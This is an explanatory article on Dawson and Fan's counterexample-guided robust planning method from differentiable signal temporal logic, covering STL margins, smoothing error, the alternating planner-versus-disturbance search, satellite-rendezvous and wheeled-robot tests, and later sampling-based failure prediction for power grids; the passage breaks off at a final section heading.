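# Counterexample-guided planning from differentiable temporal logic (Dawson and Fan, 2022)

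## What problem does the method address?

Counterexample-guided planning from differentiable temporal logic is a robotics method that turns a formal description of a task into a motion plan and tries to make that plan work even under bad conditions. Charles Dawson and Chuchu Fan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced it in *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic* (2022). Their planner improves a plan, then searches for the disturbance that hurts the plan most, such as a gust of wind or an unlucky starting position. It then improves the plan again, taking that disturbance into account along with any found earlier.

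The preprint appeared in March 2022, and Dawson and Fan presented the work that October at IROS 2022, a large robotics conference in Kyoto. It later became the second of four contributions in Dawson's MIT thesis, *Breaking things so you don't have to* (2024). The other three are a general framework for design and verification, a Bayesian way of predicting varied failures, and a method for diagnosing failures after they happen. Dawson has since turned to power grids and buildings, according to his website.

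### Signal temporal logic

People tend to describe a task by its conditions, such as stopping at two shops and getting home within half an hour, or landing on any of three pads while keeping clear of other aircraft. Robots usually need something more concrete, such as a trajectory to follow. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language that can express a task's conditions by stating what a measured quantity must do over time. An STL formula that a plan has to satisfy is called a specification. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced STL in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* to check recorded signals against requirements, and it was later used for planning.

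The smallest formula is a predicate, an inequality about the present moment such as "the distance to the target is at most 0.1 m". Larger formulas combine predicates through "and", "or", "not" and three temporal operators, each of which can have a time interval. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment, such as the robot staying at least a metre from the wall for the next ten minutes. "Eventually" requires a condition to hold at one moment or more, such as the robot reaching its charger at some point in the next hour. "Until" requires one condition to hold until a second becomes true, and the second must become true at some point. For example, the robot must keep its gripper closed until the cup is over the table.

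A formula can also nest operators. In an example from Maler and Ničković, a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger fires, the signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The second requirement nests an "always" inside an "eventually" inside another "always".

Older languages such as linear temporal logic (LTL) deal with statements that are either true or false, and with the order in which they become so. STL adds continuous signals and explicit time limits, as Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in their tutorial, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*.

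### The margin of one run

Because the predicates are numerical, STL can grade a run of the robot as well as pass or fail it. The grade is the margin, written ρ. It is positive when the run satisfies the specification and negative when the run violates it. To compute it, one rewrites each predicate as "some function μ of the state is at least zero", evaluates μ, and works outwards through the formula:

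| Formula | Margin at time t |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| always φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all times t′ in the interval |
| eventually φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over all times t′ in the interval |
| φ₁ until φ₂ | the maximum, over times t′ in the interval, of the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t to t′ |

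Suppose the specification is "eventually within 0.1 m of the target", and a run passes through distances of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.05 m. The predicate is 0.1 − distance ≥ 0, and its left side takes the values −2.9, −1.1 and 0.05. "Eventually" takes the largest, so ρ = max(−2.9, −1.1, 0.05) = 0.05, and the run succeeds with a margin of 5 cm. The same run would score −2.9 under "always within 0.1 m". No run can score more than 0.1 on the original specification, since distance cannot be negative.

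A single predicate at a single moment therefore determines the margin of the whole run. If the specification also required a speed below 2 m/s throughout, and the robot's top speed was 1.5 m/s, the speed requirement would score 0.5 but the whole specification would still score 0.05. The comparison is between metres and metres per second, so the choice of units can change which requirement has the smallest margin, but not whether the run succeeds. The margin measures slack in distance or speed, not time. Tumova and colleagues mention a separate temporal margin for tolerance of delays, but Dawson and Fan do not use it.

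### Why a good margin does not make a robust plan

The literature calls ρ the "robustness" of a run, but Dawson and Fan distinguish this from the robustness of a plan. The margin ρ describes one execution of a plan and gives little information about the next, when the wind may be different. Here, a plan is robust if its margin stays positive for every disturbance in a stated set.

In a made-up example, two plans aim to land a drone within 0.1 m of a mark. Plan A has a margin of 0.09 in still air and −0.40 in a crosswind. Plan B has a margin of 0.03 in still air and 0.02 in the crosswind. A planner that evaluates plans only in still air picks A. If still air and that crosswind are the only conditions in the stated set, only B is robust.

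A large margin gives some protection, provided that something limits how far a disturbance can push the run. The rules in the table consist of maxima, minima and changes of sign, so a disturbance that shifts every predicate's value by at most 0.05 also shifts the margin by at most 0.05, and a run with a margin of 0.06 still satisfies the specification. But small pushes add up. A drone that drifts at 0.1 m/s without correction is 6 m off course after a minute, which is too far for a margin of centimetres to absorb. Dawson and Fan criticise earlier planners on similar grounds. Those planners were designed to maximise the margin, with robustness expected as a by-product, but small changes in the environment could still make the plan fail.

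### A game in which the planner moves first

Dawson and Fan therefore include the disturbance in the planning problem. They divide everything that affects a run into the plan, θ, which the planner chooses in advance, and the disturbance, χ, which the planner cannot choose and which is restricted to a stated set. The plan includes waypoints and the gains of the controller that tracks them. A simulator takes θ and χ and returns the robot's sequence of states. Dawson and Fan assume that this simulator is known and deterministic, so the same θ and χ always produce the same run, and χ is the only source of uncertainty.

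The planner commits to θ first. An imagined opponent then sees θ and picks the χ that does it the most harm. The score is a cost:

J(θ, χ) = −ρ(θ, χ) + λ · J_other(θ, χ)

ρ(θ, χ) is the margin of the simulated run, and it has a minus sign because the planner minimises cost. J_other covers secondary concerns such as fuel, and its weight λ is usually small so that satisfying the specification comes first. The goal is to find the plan that minimises the maximum of J over all disturbances in the set. (The paper prints the two operators in the opposite order, but its description of who moves first requires the order used here.) With λ at zero, plan A above has a worst-case cost of 0.40 and plan B has one of −0.02, so B is better.

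The paper uses the example of a drone flying through wind. The specification might require the drone to eventually reach a goal and always avoid some obstacles. The plan contains the waypoints and the settings of the tracking controller. The disturbance is the force of the wind, and the extra cost is a small penalty on large control inputs, to save the battery. The controller still corrects the drone's course during the flight, but it follows a rule that the planner fixed before take-off.

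Other versions of the game give the robot more information. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Tunable Reactive Synthesis for Lipschitz-Bounded Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, arranged such problems in a hierarchy by how much information the controller has about the opponent's moves. Dawson and Fan's planner is given only the set those moves come from.

Real wind does not adapt to a flight plan, but a plan that works in the worst case needs no estimate of how likely each disturbance is. The drawback is that such a plan can be too cautious. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2015) tested this kind of caution in a building-heating experiment in *Reactive Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They compared a controller that treated its temperature forecasts as exact with one that allowed for errors of up to 3°F in the neighbouring rooms and outdoors. The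 second began heating one half-hour step earlier and kept the occupied room warmer than necessary, even though the forecasts in the test were exactly right.

### Gradients and local search

Solving this game exactly is infeasible for general nonlinear systems, so Dawson and Fan use local search. A local search starts from an initial guess, uses the gradient (the direction in which the objective changes fastest) to take a small improving step, and repeats until small steps stop helping. The result may be the best only among nearby solutions. If a drone's first path goes to the left of a building, small changes to the waypoints will improve that path, but the search may never find the shorter route on the right, because every path in between runs through the building.

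The planner gets its gradients from automatic differentiation. A program that computes a cost is a chain of elementary operations, such as additions, products and sines, whose derivatives are known. Automatic differentiation combines these derivatives with the chain rule as the program runs, and produces numerical derivatives accurate to machine precision. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, contrast this with finite differences, where one changes each input slightly and runs the program again. With a thousand inputs, that takes about a thousand extra runs and introduces rounding errors. The "reverse mode" of automatic differentiation works backwards from the output and obtains all thousand derivatives in one pass. *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) recommends it when inputs far outnumber outputs, as they do for a planner with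 many waypoints and a single cost. The maxima and minima in the margin have corners where gradients jump, so the planner uses a smoothed margin.

### What earlier planners gave up

Planning from temporal logic was well established by 2022. The oldest family of planners replaces the robot's continuous surroundings with a discrete abstraction, a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are possible moves between them. The planner translates an LTL specification into an automaton that tracks progress through the task, combines the automaton with the graph, and searches the result for a path that can satisfy the specification. If no such path exists, no strategy on that graph can satisfy the specification. Some of these planners also handle disturbances by treating the search as a game on the graph.

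Planners that divide the state space into cells scale poorly with the number of state variables. If each variable is divided into ten intervals, two variables give 100 cells, but the six that describe a satellite's motion (three positions and three velocities) give a million. Raman and colleagues wrote that such planners, when they react to an uncertain environment, do not typically handle more than two or three continuous variables.

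Mixed-integer planners avoid the grid by keeping the state continuous. They encode the specification as linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, as *Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2014) did for models of a small power grid and a heating system. For "eventually", the encoding has one such variable per time step. The solver must set at least one of them to yes, and the margin may not exceed the predicate's value at any step set to yes. If the dynamics and predicates are linear, an exact solver can find the best plan for the time-sampled model or prove that none exists. Such a planner is sound (every plan it returns satisfies the specification) and complete (it finds a plan whenever one exists).

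Solving the program exactly can be slow, especially for long tasks. The number of yes-or-no variables grows with the number of time steps multiplied by the number of operators in the formula, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Some planners in this family already learned from counterexamples. Raman and colleagues' planner finds inputs that satisfy the specification for every disturbance collected so far, then solves a second program to find the disturbance that makes the margin as small as possible. If the margin is still positive, no disturbance in the set can break the plan, and the planner returns it. Otherwise, the planner adds the disturbance to the collection and repeats the process. In their heating example, most time steps needed fewer than two rounds. Two years later, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues extended the approach by using each counterexample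 to rule out as many controllers as possible. But every round requires solving at least one more mixed-integer program, and Dawson and Fan found that a single one could take more than an hour on their satellite missions.

Gradient planners trade exactness for speed. They smooth the margin and improve the plan by local search, so they can handle many dimensions and any differentiable dynamics or constraints. They are not complete, so a good plan may exist even when the search fails. Tumova and colleagues add that such planners need a good first guess, often one that already satisfies the specification. The gradient planners that Dawson and Fan aimed to improve also ignored disturbances and maximised the margin of a single predicted run.

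Dawson and Fan wanted to combine the speed of these planners with a search for counterexamples. Earlier work had differentiated the margin with respect to the plan, but they knew of none that had differentiated it with respect to the disturbance. This second gradient lets their method look for the worst case without an exact solver. In exchange, they accept weaker guarantees. The margin is part of the cost in their problem and not a constraint, so the planner can finish with a plan that violates the specification, and its failure to find a good plan does not show that none exists.

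## How does the planner search for a plan and for what breaks it?

The planner adjusts the plan θ to lower the cost J, and an imagined opponent adjusts the disturbance χ to raise it. Both follow gradients of J, so a computer has to be able to differentiate both the simulator that produces a run and the margin used to score it.

### Gradients through the simulator

Dawson and Fan wrote their simulator in JAX, a Python library for automatic differentiation. The simulator integrates the robot's equations of motion in small steps. These equations can depend on the plan, the disturbance and the time. Each step is ordinary arithmetic, so JAX can differentiate the whole simulation.

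Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, write out the chain rule behind this. A parameter affects the next state directly, and also through the current state, which it has already affected. For a made-up example, suppose a drone is x metres from its mark. At each step, its controller removes a fraction g of that distance and the wind adds w metres:

x(t+1) = x(t) − g · x(t) + w

The gain g is part of the plan, and the wind w is the disturbance. Starting from x = 1 with g = 0.5 and w = 0.2, the distance goes to 0.7, 0.55 and then 0.475 m. The derivatives of these distances with respect to w are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, because each step halves the earlier effect of the wind and adds 1. The derivatives with respect to g are −1, −1.2 and −1.15. If the planner minimizes the final distance and the opponent maximizes it, the planner should therefore raise the gain slightly, and the opponent should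 strengthen the wind.

Dawson and Fan had not seen the gradient with respect to the disturbance in earlier STL planners, and the simulator needs nothing extra to compute it. The gradient with respect to the plan covers both waypoints and controller gains, so the planner can tune a path and the controller that follows it together. Some earlier planners treated the two separately.

Computing gradients typically increases running time two to three times, according to Dawson and Fan (2023) in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*. Gradients can also be hard to compute. Some simulators, especially for robots that handle objects, have no formula for the next state and must solve an optimisation problem at every step. Dawson and colleagues say that differentiating through the solver's iterations usually gives poor gradients, and they recommend using the implicit function theorem, a result from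 calculus, instead. Collisions between rigid bodies also break the smoothness that gradient methods rely on. The 2022 tests used satellites in free flight and a wheeled robot, both of which have explicit, smooth equations of motion.

### The smoothed margin

An exact maximum passes the whole gradient to whichever sample is largest, which is why the margin's gradient jumps when another sample overtakes it. Dawson and Fan replace the maximum with a soft version that earlier gradient planners had also used:

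softmax(x₁, …, x_m) = (1/k) · log(exp(k·x₁) + … + exp(k·x_m))

The soft minimum is the same function with the signs flipped, −softmax(−x₁, …, −x_m). As the sharpness k grows, the soft versions approach the exact ones. The soft maximum gives every sample some of the gradient, and samples with larger values get more. In the previous section's landing example, the predicate took the values −2.9, −1.1 and 0.05, so the exact maximum was 0.05. At k = 1, the soft maximum is 0.36, and the three samples get 4%, 23% and 73% of the gradient. At k = 10, the soft maximum is 0.05 to four decimal places, and the last sample gets practically all the gradient.

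Speed matters too, because each search evaluates the margin many times. Dawson and Fan implemented algorithms whose running time grows linearly with the length of the run. An earlier tool, stlcg, took quadratic time for "until", so doubling the length of a run quadrupled the work. The saving comes from reusing results. For an "until" with no time limit, one can start at the end of the run and work backwards:

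U(t) = min(ρ(φ₁, t), max(ρ(φ₂, t), U(t+1)))

Here U(t) is the margin of "φ₁ until φ₂" at time t, and one pass computes it for every t. More recent tools use parallel hardware instead. *STLCG++* (2025), the successor to stlcg, uses masks to process all time steps at once. *ScanSTL* (2026) also evaluates the exact margin in parallel, but it offers the smoothed "until" only as a reference version, because its fast method regroups minima and maxima, which is valid only for the exact operators. The value of a smoothed "until" can therefore change slightly with the order in which a program combines its terms.

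### A positive smoothed margin can be wrong

The soft maximum of m values is never below the exact maximum and exceeds it by at most log(m)/k, a bound it reaches when all the values are equal. The soft minimum is never above the exact minimum and falls below it by at most the same amount. Smoothing therefore makes "always" and "and" look harder to satisfy than they are, and makes "eventually" and "or" look easier.

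Suppose the drone must eventually come within 0.1 m of its mark, but is 0.12 m away at each of three samples. The exact margin is −0.02, so the run fails. At k = 10, the soft maximum is −0.02 + log(3)/10, or about +0.09, so a run can fail the specification even when its smoothed margin is positive. With 100 samples, the error could reach 0.46, more than four times the drone's tolerance.

A larger k shrinks the error but makes the gradient more abrupt again. Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025) point out in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that the exponentials also grow so fast that the calculation can become numerically unstable. Neither Dawson and Fan's paper nor the README of its code repository, MIT-REALM's *architect_rss_22*, gives the value of k. Computing the exact margin of a finished run takes one more pass and settles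 whether that run succeeded, but both players will still have searched using a distorted cost.

### Recent repairs

The simplest repair is to subtract the largest possible error, log(m)/k, from every soft maximum. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) does this for "or", where m is 2. The result can never exceed the exact margin, so a positive value does prove satisfaction. The drawback is that it rejects some good runs:

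| Predicate at three samples | Exact maximum | Soft maximum, k = 10 | Shifted soft maximum, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02, −0.02, −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| −2.9, −1.1, 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.06 |

Long tasks cause a second problem. Keeping the error below a fixed ε over m samples requires k = log(m)/ε, a conversion that *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) uses to compare smoothing methods fairly. For an error of 0.02 with 100 samples, k has to be about 230. Even then, every sample contributes to the gradient, so a brief violation can have little effect on it when many harmless samples have similar values.

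Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *SparseMax-∂STL*. Their example is a robot arm that must stay out of a person's reach until it has picked up a part. Suppose the arm briefly cuts through the forbidden zone, then waits outside and picks up the part. The "until" operator assigns a score to each moment at which the pick could count. Every score includes the same earlier intrusion, so the scores tie, which is when the soft maximum errs most. Damera and colleagues proved that if the intrusion is shallow enough, the smoothed margin can still be positive.

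The paper replaces the exact maximum or minimum with a weighted average of the samples, using a penalty of strength γ for putting too much weight on a few of them. Samples far enough from the extreme get a weight of exactly zero. After a constant shift, the result is never above the exact maximum or minimum and never more than γ/2 below it, however many samples there are. In a nested formula these errors add up from level to level, so one can calculate the worst total error before planning starts.

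When Damera and colleagues lengthened the arm's task from 10 to 80 seconds in simulation, the share of the gradient on the violating samples fell from 0.22 to 0.04 with the shifted soft maximum and minimum, but stayed at 1 with their method. They also planned a path for a simple wheeled robot, using the smoothed margin as a constraint. The path violated the specification when they used the ordinary soft maximum but satisfied it when they used their version.

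Han and colleagues remove the approximation. A minimum is at least δ exactly when every value is at least δ. A maximum is at least δ exactly when some weighted average of the values is at least δ, because no average can exceed the largest value, and putting all the weight on that value gives an average equal to it. Their solver chooses these weights along with the trajectory. The problem stays smooth, and its best possible value is the same as for the exact margin. However, the number of extra variables grows linearly with the size of the formula written out over all time steps, and a local solver may still miss the best solution. Using this method would also require a bigger change to Dawson and Fan's planner, which has the margin in its cost and not in constraints, whereas the shifted and sparse versions could directly replace the soft maximum and minimum.

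A formal proof of correctness does not necessarily bound the error. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify a smoothed margin and its derivatives, and generated working code from the verified definitions. The proof that the derivatives are correct holds at any level of smoothing, but the soundness theorem, which links the sign of the margin to the truth of the specification, concerns the limit in which the smoothing vanishes. At a fixed level of smoothing, the soft maximum in *GradSTL* has the same kind of error as Dawson and Fan's.

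### The algorithm, step by step

The search is a short loop that uses gradients for both players. Its two settings are the initial number of disturbances, N₀, and the maximum number of rounds, M. Dawson and Fan used N₀ = 8 and M = 10 in their satellite tests.

1. Draw N₀ disturbances uniformly at random from the stated set, and store them.
2. Find the plan θ with the lowest average cost over all the stored disturbances.
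3. Hold that plan fixed, and find the disturbance χ that gives it the highest cost.
4. If this χ is the same as in the previous round, stop.
5. Otherwise, store χ and go back to step 2, unless M rounds have passed.

The algorithm returns the latest plan and the stored disturbances. In practice, steps 2 and 3 are local searches, so they may not find the true minimum and maximum that the pseudocode specifies. Step 5 stores the disturbance as a counterexample even if the plan still succeeds under it. If the loop ends because it reaches the round limit, the planner does not revise the plan in response to the last counterexample.

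Dawson and Fan built the loop from three existing ideas. The alternation comes from Gauss-Seidel methods, which take turns adjusting each group of variables while holding the others fixed. In plain alternation, the planner responds only to the latest disturbance and the opponent only to the latest plan. If this process converges, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Dawson and Fan look for a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain by making a small change. But plain alternation may never converge, and a plan made for one disturbance can be badly wrong for another.

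To make the plan less dependent on one disturbance, Dawson and Fan borrowed from domain randomization, a machine-learning technique that optimises average performance over randomly drawn conditions. The random starting set and the average in step 2 come from this technique. On its own, domain randomization can need a great many samples. If six quantities are uncertain and the worst case has all of them near one end of their ranges, a uniform random draw lands in the worst tenth of all six ranges about once in a million tries.

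The third idea, learning from counterexamples, makes the samples more useful. The alternation already produces a damaging disturbance in every round, so the planner keeps it as a sample instead of drawing more at random. Dawson and Fan's planner minimises an average over its samples, so a good result on seven disturbances can offset a failure on the eighth. Raman and colleagues' mixed-integer planner, by contrast, had to satisfy the specification for every stored counterexample.

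### A game small enough to solve by hand

A toy game shows what storing the disturbances achieves. Let θ and χ each be a number between −1 and 1, with cost

J(θ, χ) = (θ − χ)²

The planner chooses θ to be close to χ, and the opponent chooses χ from the interval [−1, 1] to be far from θ. If the planner commits first, its best choice is θ = 0, because χ can then be at most 1 away, for a cost of 1. For any other θ, one end of the interval is more than 1 away.

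Suppose plain alternation starts with the disturbance χ = 0.5. The planner moves to θ = 0.5, and the opponent responds with χ = −1. The planner follows to −1, the opponent moves to 1, and they keep moving between the two ends forever. Every plan after the first has a worst-case cost of 4, the highest possible. The process never settles because this game has no Nash equilibrium. If θ and χ are equal, the opponent gains by moving away, and if they differ, the planner gains by moving closer.

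Now take Dawson and Fan's algorithm with the same single starting disturbance. The plan with the lowest average squared distance to the stored values is their mean:

| Round | Stored disturbances | Plan θ | Worst χ | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5, −1 | −0.25 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.5, −1, 1 | 0.167 | −1 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 0.5, −1, 1, −1 | −0.125 | 1 | 1.27 |

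The opponent still jumps from end to end, but each jump now moves the plan less. After n rounds, the plan is 0.5/n away from the best choice, and the worst-case cost is (1 + 0.5/n)², which approaches 1 as n grows. The stopping rule never applies, because it compares each counterexample only with the previous one, and here those two always differ. With M = 10, the algorithm would return θ = −0.05, which has a worst-case cost of 1.10.

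The table is for an opponent that always finds the worst χ, but a gradient search can miss it. For a fixed θ, the cost is lowest at χ = θ and rises on both sides, so the search moves away from θ on whichever side it starts. Against θ = 0.5, a search that starts from χ = 0.8 ends at χ = 1 and finds a cost of 0.25, while the true worst case is 2.25, at the other end of the range. In 2023, Dawson and Fan identified this drawback of gradient-based adversarial methods, including their own 2022 method. Such methods search locally and typically produce only one counterexample.

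### The order of the maximum and the minimum

The order of the two operators in the paper's first equation changes the value of the same toy game. Dawson and Fan write the problem as a maximum over χ of a minimum over θ. The outer operator belongs to the player who moves first, so the opponent commits to χ and the planner responds. The planner then copies χ, and the value is 0. If the order is reversed, the planner commits first and the value is 1.

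The planner moves second in the printed problem, which never hurts it, so the problem may overstate the planner's prospects but never understates them. For a drone, this would mean choosing the flight plan after measuring the wind. The two versions have the same value when the game has a Nash equilibrium, but many games, including this one, don't have one.

Step 3 holds the plan fixed while the opponent searches, so the algorithm matches the paper's description in words, where the planner commits first. Dawson and Fan's 2023 paper also writes the problem as a minimum over designs of a maximum over disturbances, and cites the 2022 planner as an example of solving it by alternating between the two. The printed order is therefore probably a mistake.

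## What did the tests show, in 2022 and afterwards?

Neither player's search is sure to find its best move, so experiments are needed to show how well the method works. Dawson and Fan ran most of their tests in a simulation where a 500 kg "chaser" satellite has to reach a "target" satellite in low Earth orbit.

### Two satellite missions

The specifications use the chaser's distance from the target, r, in metres, and its speed relative to the target, v, in metres per second.

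| Requirement | Formula | Missions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the target | eventually (r ≤ 0.1) | 1 and 2 |
| Obey the speed limit | (r ≥ 2) until always (v ≤ 0.1) | 1 and 2 |
| Loiter | eventually, always for 10 s (r ≥ 2 and r ≤ 3) | 2 only |

The chaser must come within 10 cm of the target. It must stay at least 2 m away until it has slowed to 0.1 m/s, and it can't exceed that speed afterwards, so the last 1.9 m of the approach takes at least 19 s. In mission 2, it must also spend 10 s between 2 and 3 m from the target. As in the earlier landing example, no run can have a margin above 0.1.

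The speed limit applies for good, so a chaser that enters the zone, leaves it and speeds up again violates the formula. In *Efficiently predicting and repairing failure modes via sampling*, a set of slides on later joint work with Dawson, Fan (2023) writes the limit as "always, if r ≤ 2 then v ≤ 0.1", which would allow the chaser to speed up again after leaving. Both versions give the same result for a chaser that slows down, enters the zone and stays there.

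Each simulated run lasts 200 s, in steps of 2 s. The plan again consists of waypoints and controller gains. The disturbance is only the chaser's starting state, which consists of six numbers:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Position away from the Earth | 10 to 13 m |
| Position along the orbit | 10 to 13 m |
| Position out of the orbital plane | −3 to 3 m |
| Velocity in each of the three directions | −1 to 1 m/s |

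This test is milder than the one with the drone in the wind because nothing disturbs the chaser after the start. The controller still has to correct the initial error, since an uncorrected velocity error of 1 m/s would put the chaser about 200 m off course by the end. But with suitable gains that error shrinks, and the chaser has more than three minutes to settle without the continuing push that steady wind or a faulty thruster would add.

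The objective function also penalized fuel use, at 0.00005 per newton-second of total impulse (thrust multiplied by time). Changing the chaser's velocity by 1 m/s takes 500 newton-seconds, which adds a penalty of 0.025. That is a quarter of the best possible margin, so fuel could noticeably affect which plan minimized the objective.

### Fifty planning runs per mission

Dawson and Fan ran each planner 50 times per mission, with different random seeds, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The closest competitor was a gradient planner from earlier work. They strengthened it with domain randomization over 32 or 64 random starting states and rewrote it to use the same kind of compiled code as their own planner, which makes the comparison of times fairer.

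| Mission | Planner | Failures in 50 runs | 95% interval for the failure rate | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counterexample-guided | 3 | 1–17% | 53.7 s |
| 1 | Domain randomization, 64 samples | 14 | 16–42% | 114.3 s |
| 2 | Counterexample-guided | 4 | 2–19% | 194.2 s |
| 2 | Domain randomization, 64 samples | 17 | 21–49% | more than twice as long |

The intervals are wide, but if the two planners were equally reliable, a gap as large as the one in mission 1 would turn up in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments. The intervals estimate how often a new planning run would produce a plan that fails from the worst starting state found for it. They do not estimate how often a given plan would fail in flight. That rate could be much lower if only a few starting states make the plan fail.

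Dawson and Fan's planner began with 8 random disturbances and added a median of 2 counterexamples in each mission. It never added more than 4 in mission 1 or 7 in mission 2. About ten disturbances, a few of them chosen to disrupt the plan, therefore worked better than 64 random ones. Both planners follow gradients and minimise an average, so the choice of samples most plausibly explains the difference. The loop stopped before its limit of ten rounds in every trial, which it did not do in the previous section's toy game.

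The mixed-integer planner did much worse, mostly because it ran out of time. It could not solve either mission to optimality within an hour, so Dawson and Fan took the best plan it had found after 500 s for mission 1 and 1,000 s for mission 2. By then it had found no feasible plan in 16 of 50 trials of mission 1 and 34 of 50 trials of mission 2, where its encoding had 2,806 yes-or-no variables. It never got far enough to use counterexamples, and the plans it returned took no account of the uncertain start. The comparison therefore shows that exact planning was too slow for these missions on that laptop, but not how robust the exact planner's plans would have been with enough time.

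These times are now mainly of historical interest. The toolbox *STLCG++*, for example, computes the margin and its gradients faster than its predecessor and runs in JAX and PyTorch. But it is a tool for building planners and does not search for disturbances, so its speed is not directly comparable to the 53.7 s above.

### What counted as a failure

For each finished plan, Dawson and Fan computed the margin under "worst-case" disturbances and counted the plan as a failure if the margin was negative. The paper does not explain how they searched for these disturbances. The README of MIT-REALM's code repository does not explain it either. It describes scripts for worst-case analysis of two other examples but does not mention the satellites.

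If the evaluation used the same local search as the planner, it could have missed the same disturbances and counted a plan as a success even though some starting state would break it. The 3 and 4 failures are therefore best read as the minimum number of plans that were not robust. The same applies to the competitors' failures, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

The paper doesn't report trying each finished plan on many random starting states. This extra check would have been simple and taken little compute, since there were only six uncertain numbers and the simulator was fast.

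### Two slips in the text

The paper defines the cost with a minus sign in front of the margin, but prints a plus sign in the satellite problem. A planner that minimised the printed cost would search for the plan that violates the specification most. Such a planner would be very unlikely to succeed in 47 of 50 trials, so the program almost certainly used a minus sign.

The other slip, in the semi-major axis of the target's orbit, is harder to dismiss. The paper gives this as 353 km, but the axis is measured from the centre of the Earth, so the orbit would be deep inside the planet. The number makes sense as a height above the ground, which corresponds to a semi-major axis of about 6,700 km. The semi-major axis determines how fast the target circles the Earth, and the equations of motion depend on that rate.

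| | Semi-major axis of 353 km | Height of 353 km |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital rate | 0.095 rad/s | 0.0011 rad/s |
| Time for one orbit | 66 s | 92 minutes |
| Acceleration away from the target, 10 m above it | 0.27 m/s² | 0.00004 m/s² |

With the printed value, the chaser would need about 136 newtons of thrust to hold its position 10 m above the target, compared with about 0.02 newtons with the correct value. The reported results are not enough to determine which value the simulation used. If it used the printed one, the comparison between planners could still be fair, but the margins and planning times would apply to an impossible orbit.

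### One run on a real robot

Dawson and Fan also tried a version of mission 2 on a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot. They replaced the satellite's equations with those of a vehicle that drives forward and steers, and dropped the speed limit because the robot is slow. Planning took 26.22 s. The robot spent the required 10 s in the observation zone and then drove into the docking zone, with a margin of 0.0255.

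This shows that a plan from the method can work outside the simulator and with a nonlinear model. However, it is a single run, and nobody tried to subject the robot to the worst-case disturbance. The margin is calculated from odometry, the robot's own estimate of how far it has moved, so any error in that estimate would affect the margin.

### Checking the search against random cases

In 2023, Dawson and Fan tested alternating gradient search again, as a baseline for a new method that treats the search for failures as a sampling problem. The new method draws many disturbances at random, with harmful and likely ones coming up most often, rather than looking for the single worst one. It adds random noise to each gradient step, then accepts or rejects the step by a rule that depends on how probable the new point is. The noise helps the search move away from a disturbance that is only locally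 the worst.

The gradient baseline in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* alternates between plans and disturbances, as the 2022 planner does, but with a population of each. Dawson and Fan tested each method's best plan on 100,000 random disturbances and compared the results with the failures the method had predicted. If a method has found the worst cases, few random disturbances should be worse.

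One task was to fly a formation of five or ten drones to a goal without breaking up their communication network, in an uncertain wind described by 1,280 parameters. Another was to schedule generators on a power grid whose lines can fail. In both, the gradient baseline's results wrongly indicated that it had repaired every predicted failure, while the random cases contained a long tail of bad outcomes. In a third task, where a team of robots had to find every member of another team that was trying to hide, the baseline did find useful failures.

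Domain randomization missed the worst cases in all three tasks. Searching for harmful disturbances was therefore still better than drawing them at random in at least one task, which is consistent with the satellite results. The sampling method predicted the worst cases accurately in all three tasks, but in the hiding task its plans were only slightly better than the gradient baseline's and no better than domain randomization's.

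### A power grid that looked safe

The power-grid tests gave the clearest numbers. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*, used two standard test networks, with 14 and 57 nodes. The planner sets the generators' output and voltage, and the opponent weakens or disconnects transmission lines. The paper cites an IROS 2022 publication for the alternating scheme, with the authors' names removed for anonymous review. The citation very probably refers to the 2022 planner paper.

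Dawson and Fan had the gradient search maintain ten predicted outages. On the 14-node network, the final schedule coped equally well with all ten, and none of them broke a voltage or power limit. But the ten outages understated the risk. When Dawson and Fan tried the schedule on a million random outages, 17.7% were worse than the worst of the ten. Each of the 20 lines had a 5% chance of failing, so almost two thirds of random draws include at least one failure.

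With the sampling method, none of the million random outages was worse than the worst predicted one. The true share of worse outages is therefore below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence, for outages drawn in the same way. The predicted worst case combined the complete loss of one line with the partial loss of another. The new schedule also had 9 times fewer failures among single outages and 11 times fewer among quadruple ones, but it cost more to run on average.

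In the MIT News article *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission*, Dawson said that if you reduce everything to the most severe or likely failure, "you lose a lot of complexity of behaviors ...". He added that searching for varied failures sometimes finds more severe ones than existing methods do. Fan wrote in her slides that adversarial optimisation "misses many failures in practice".

### How much of this applies to the 2022 planner?

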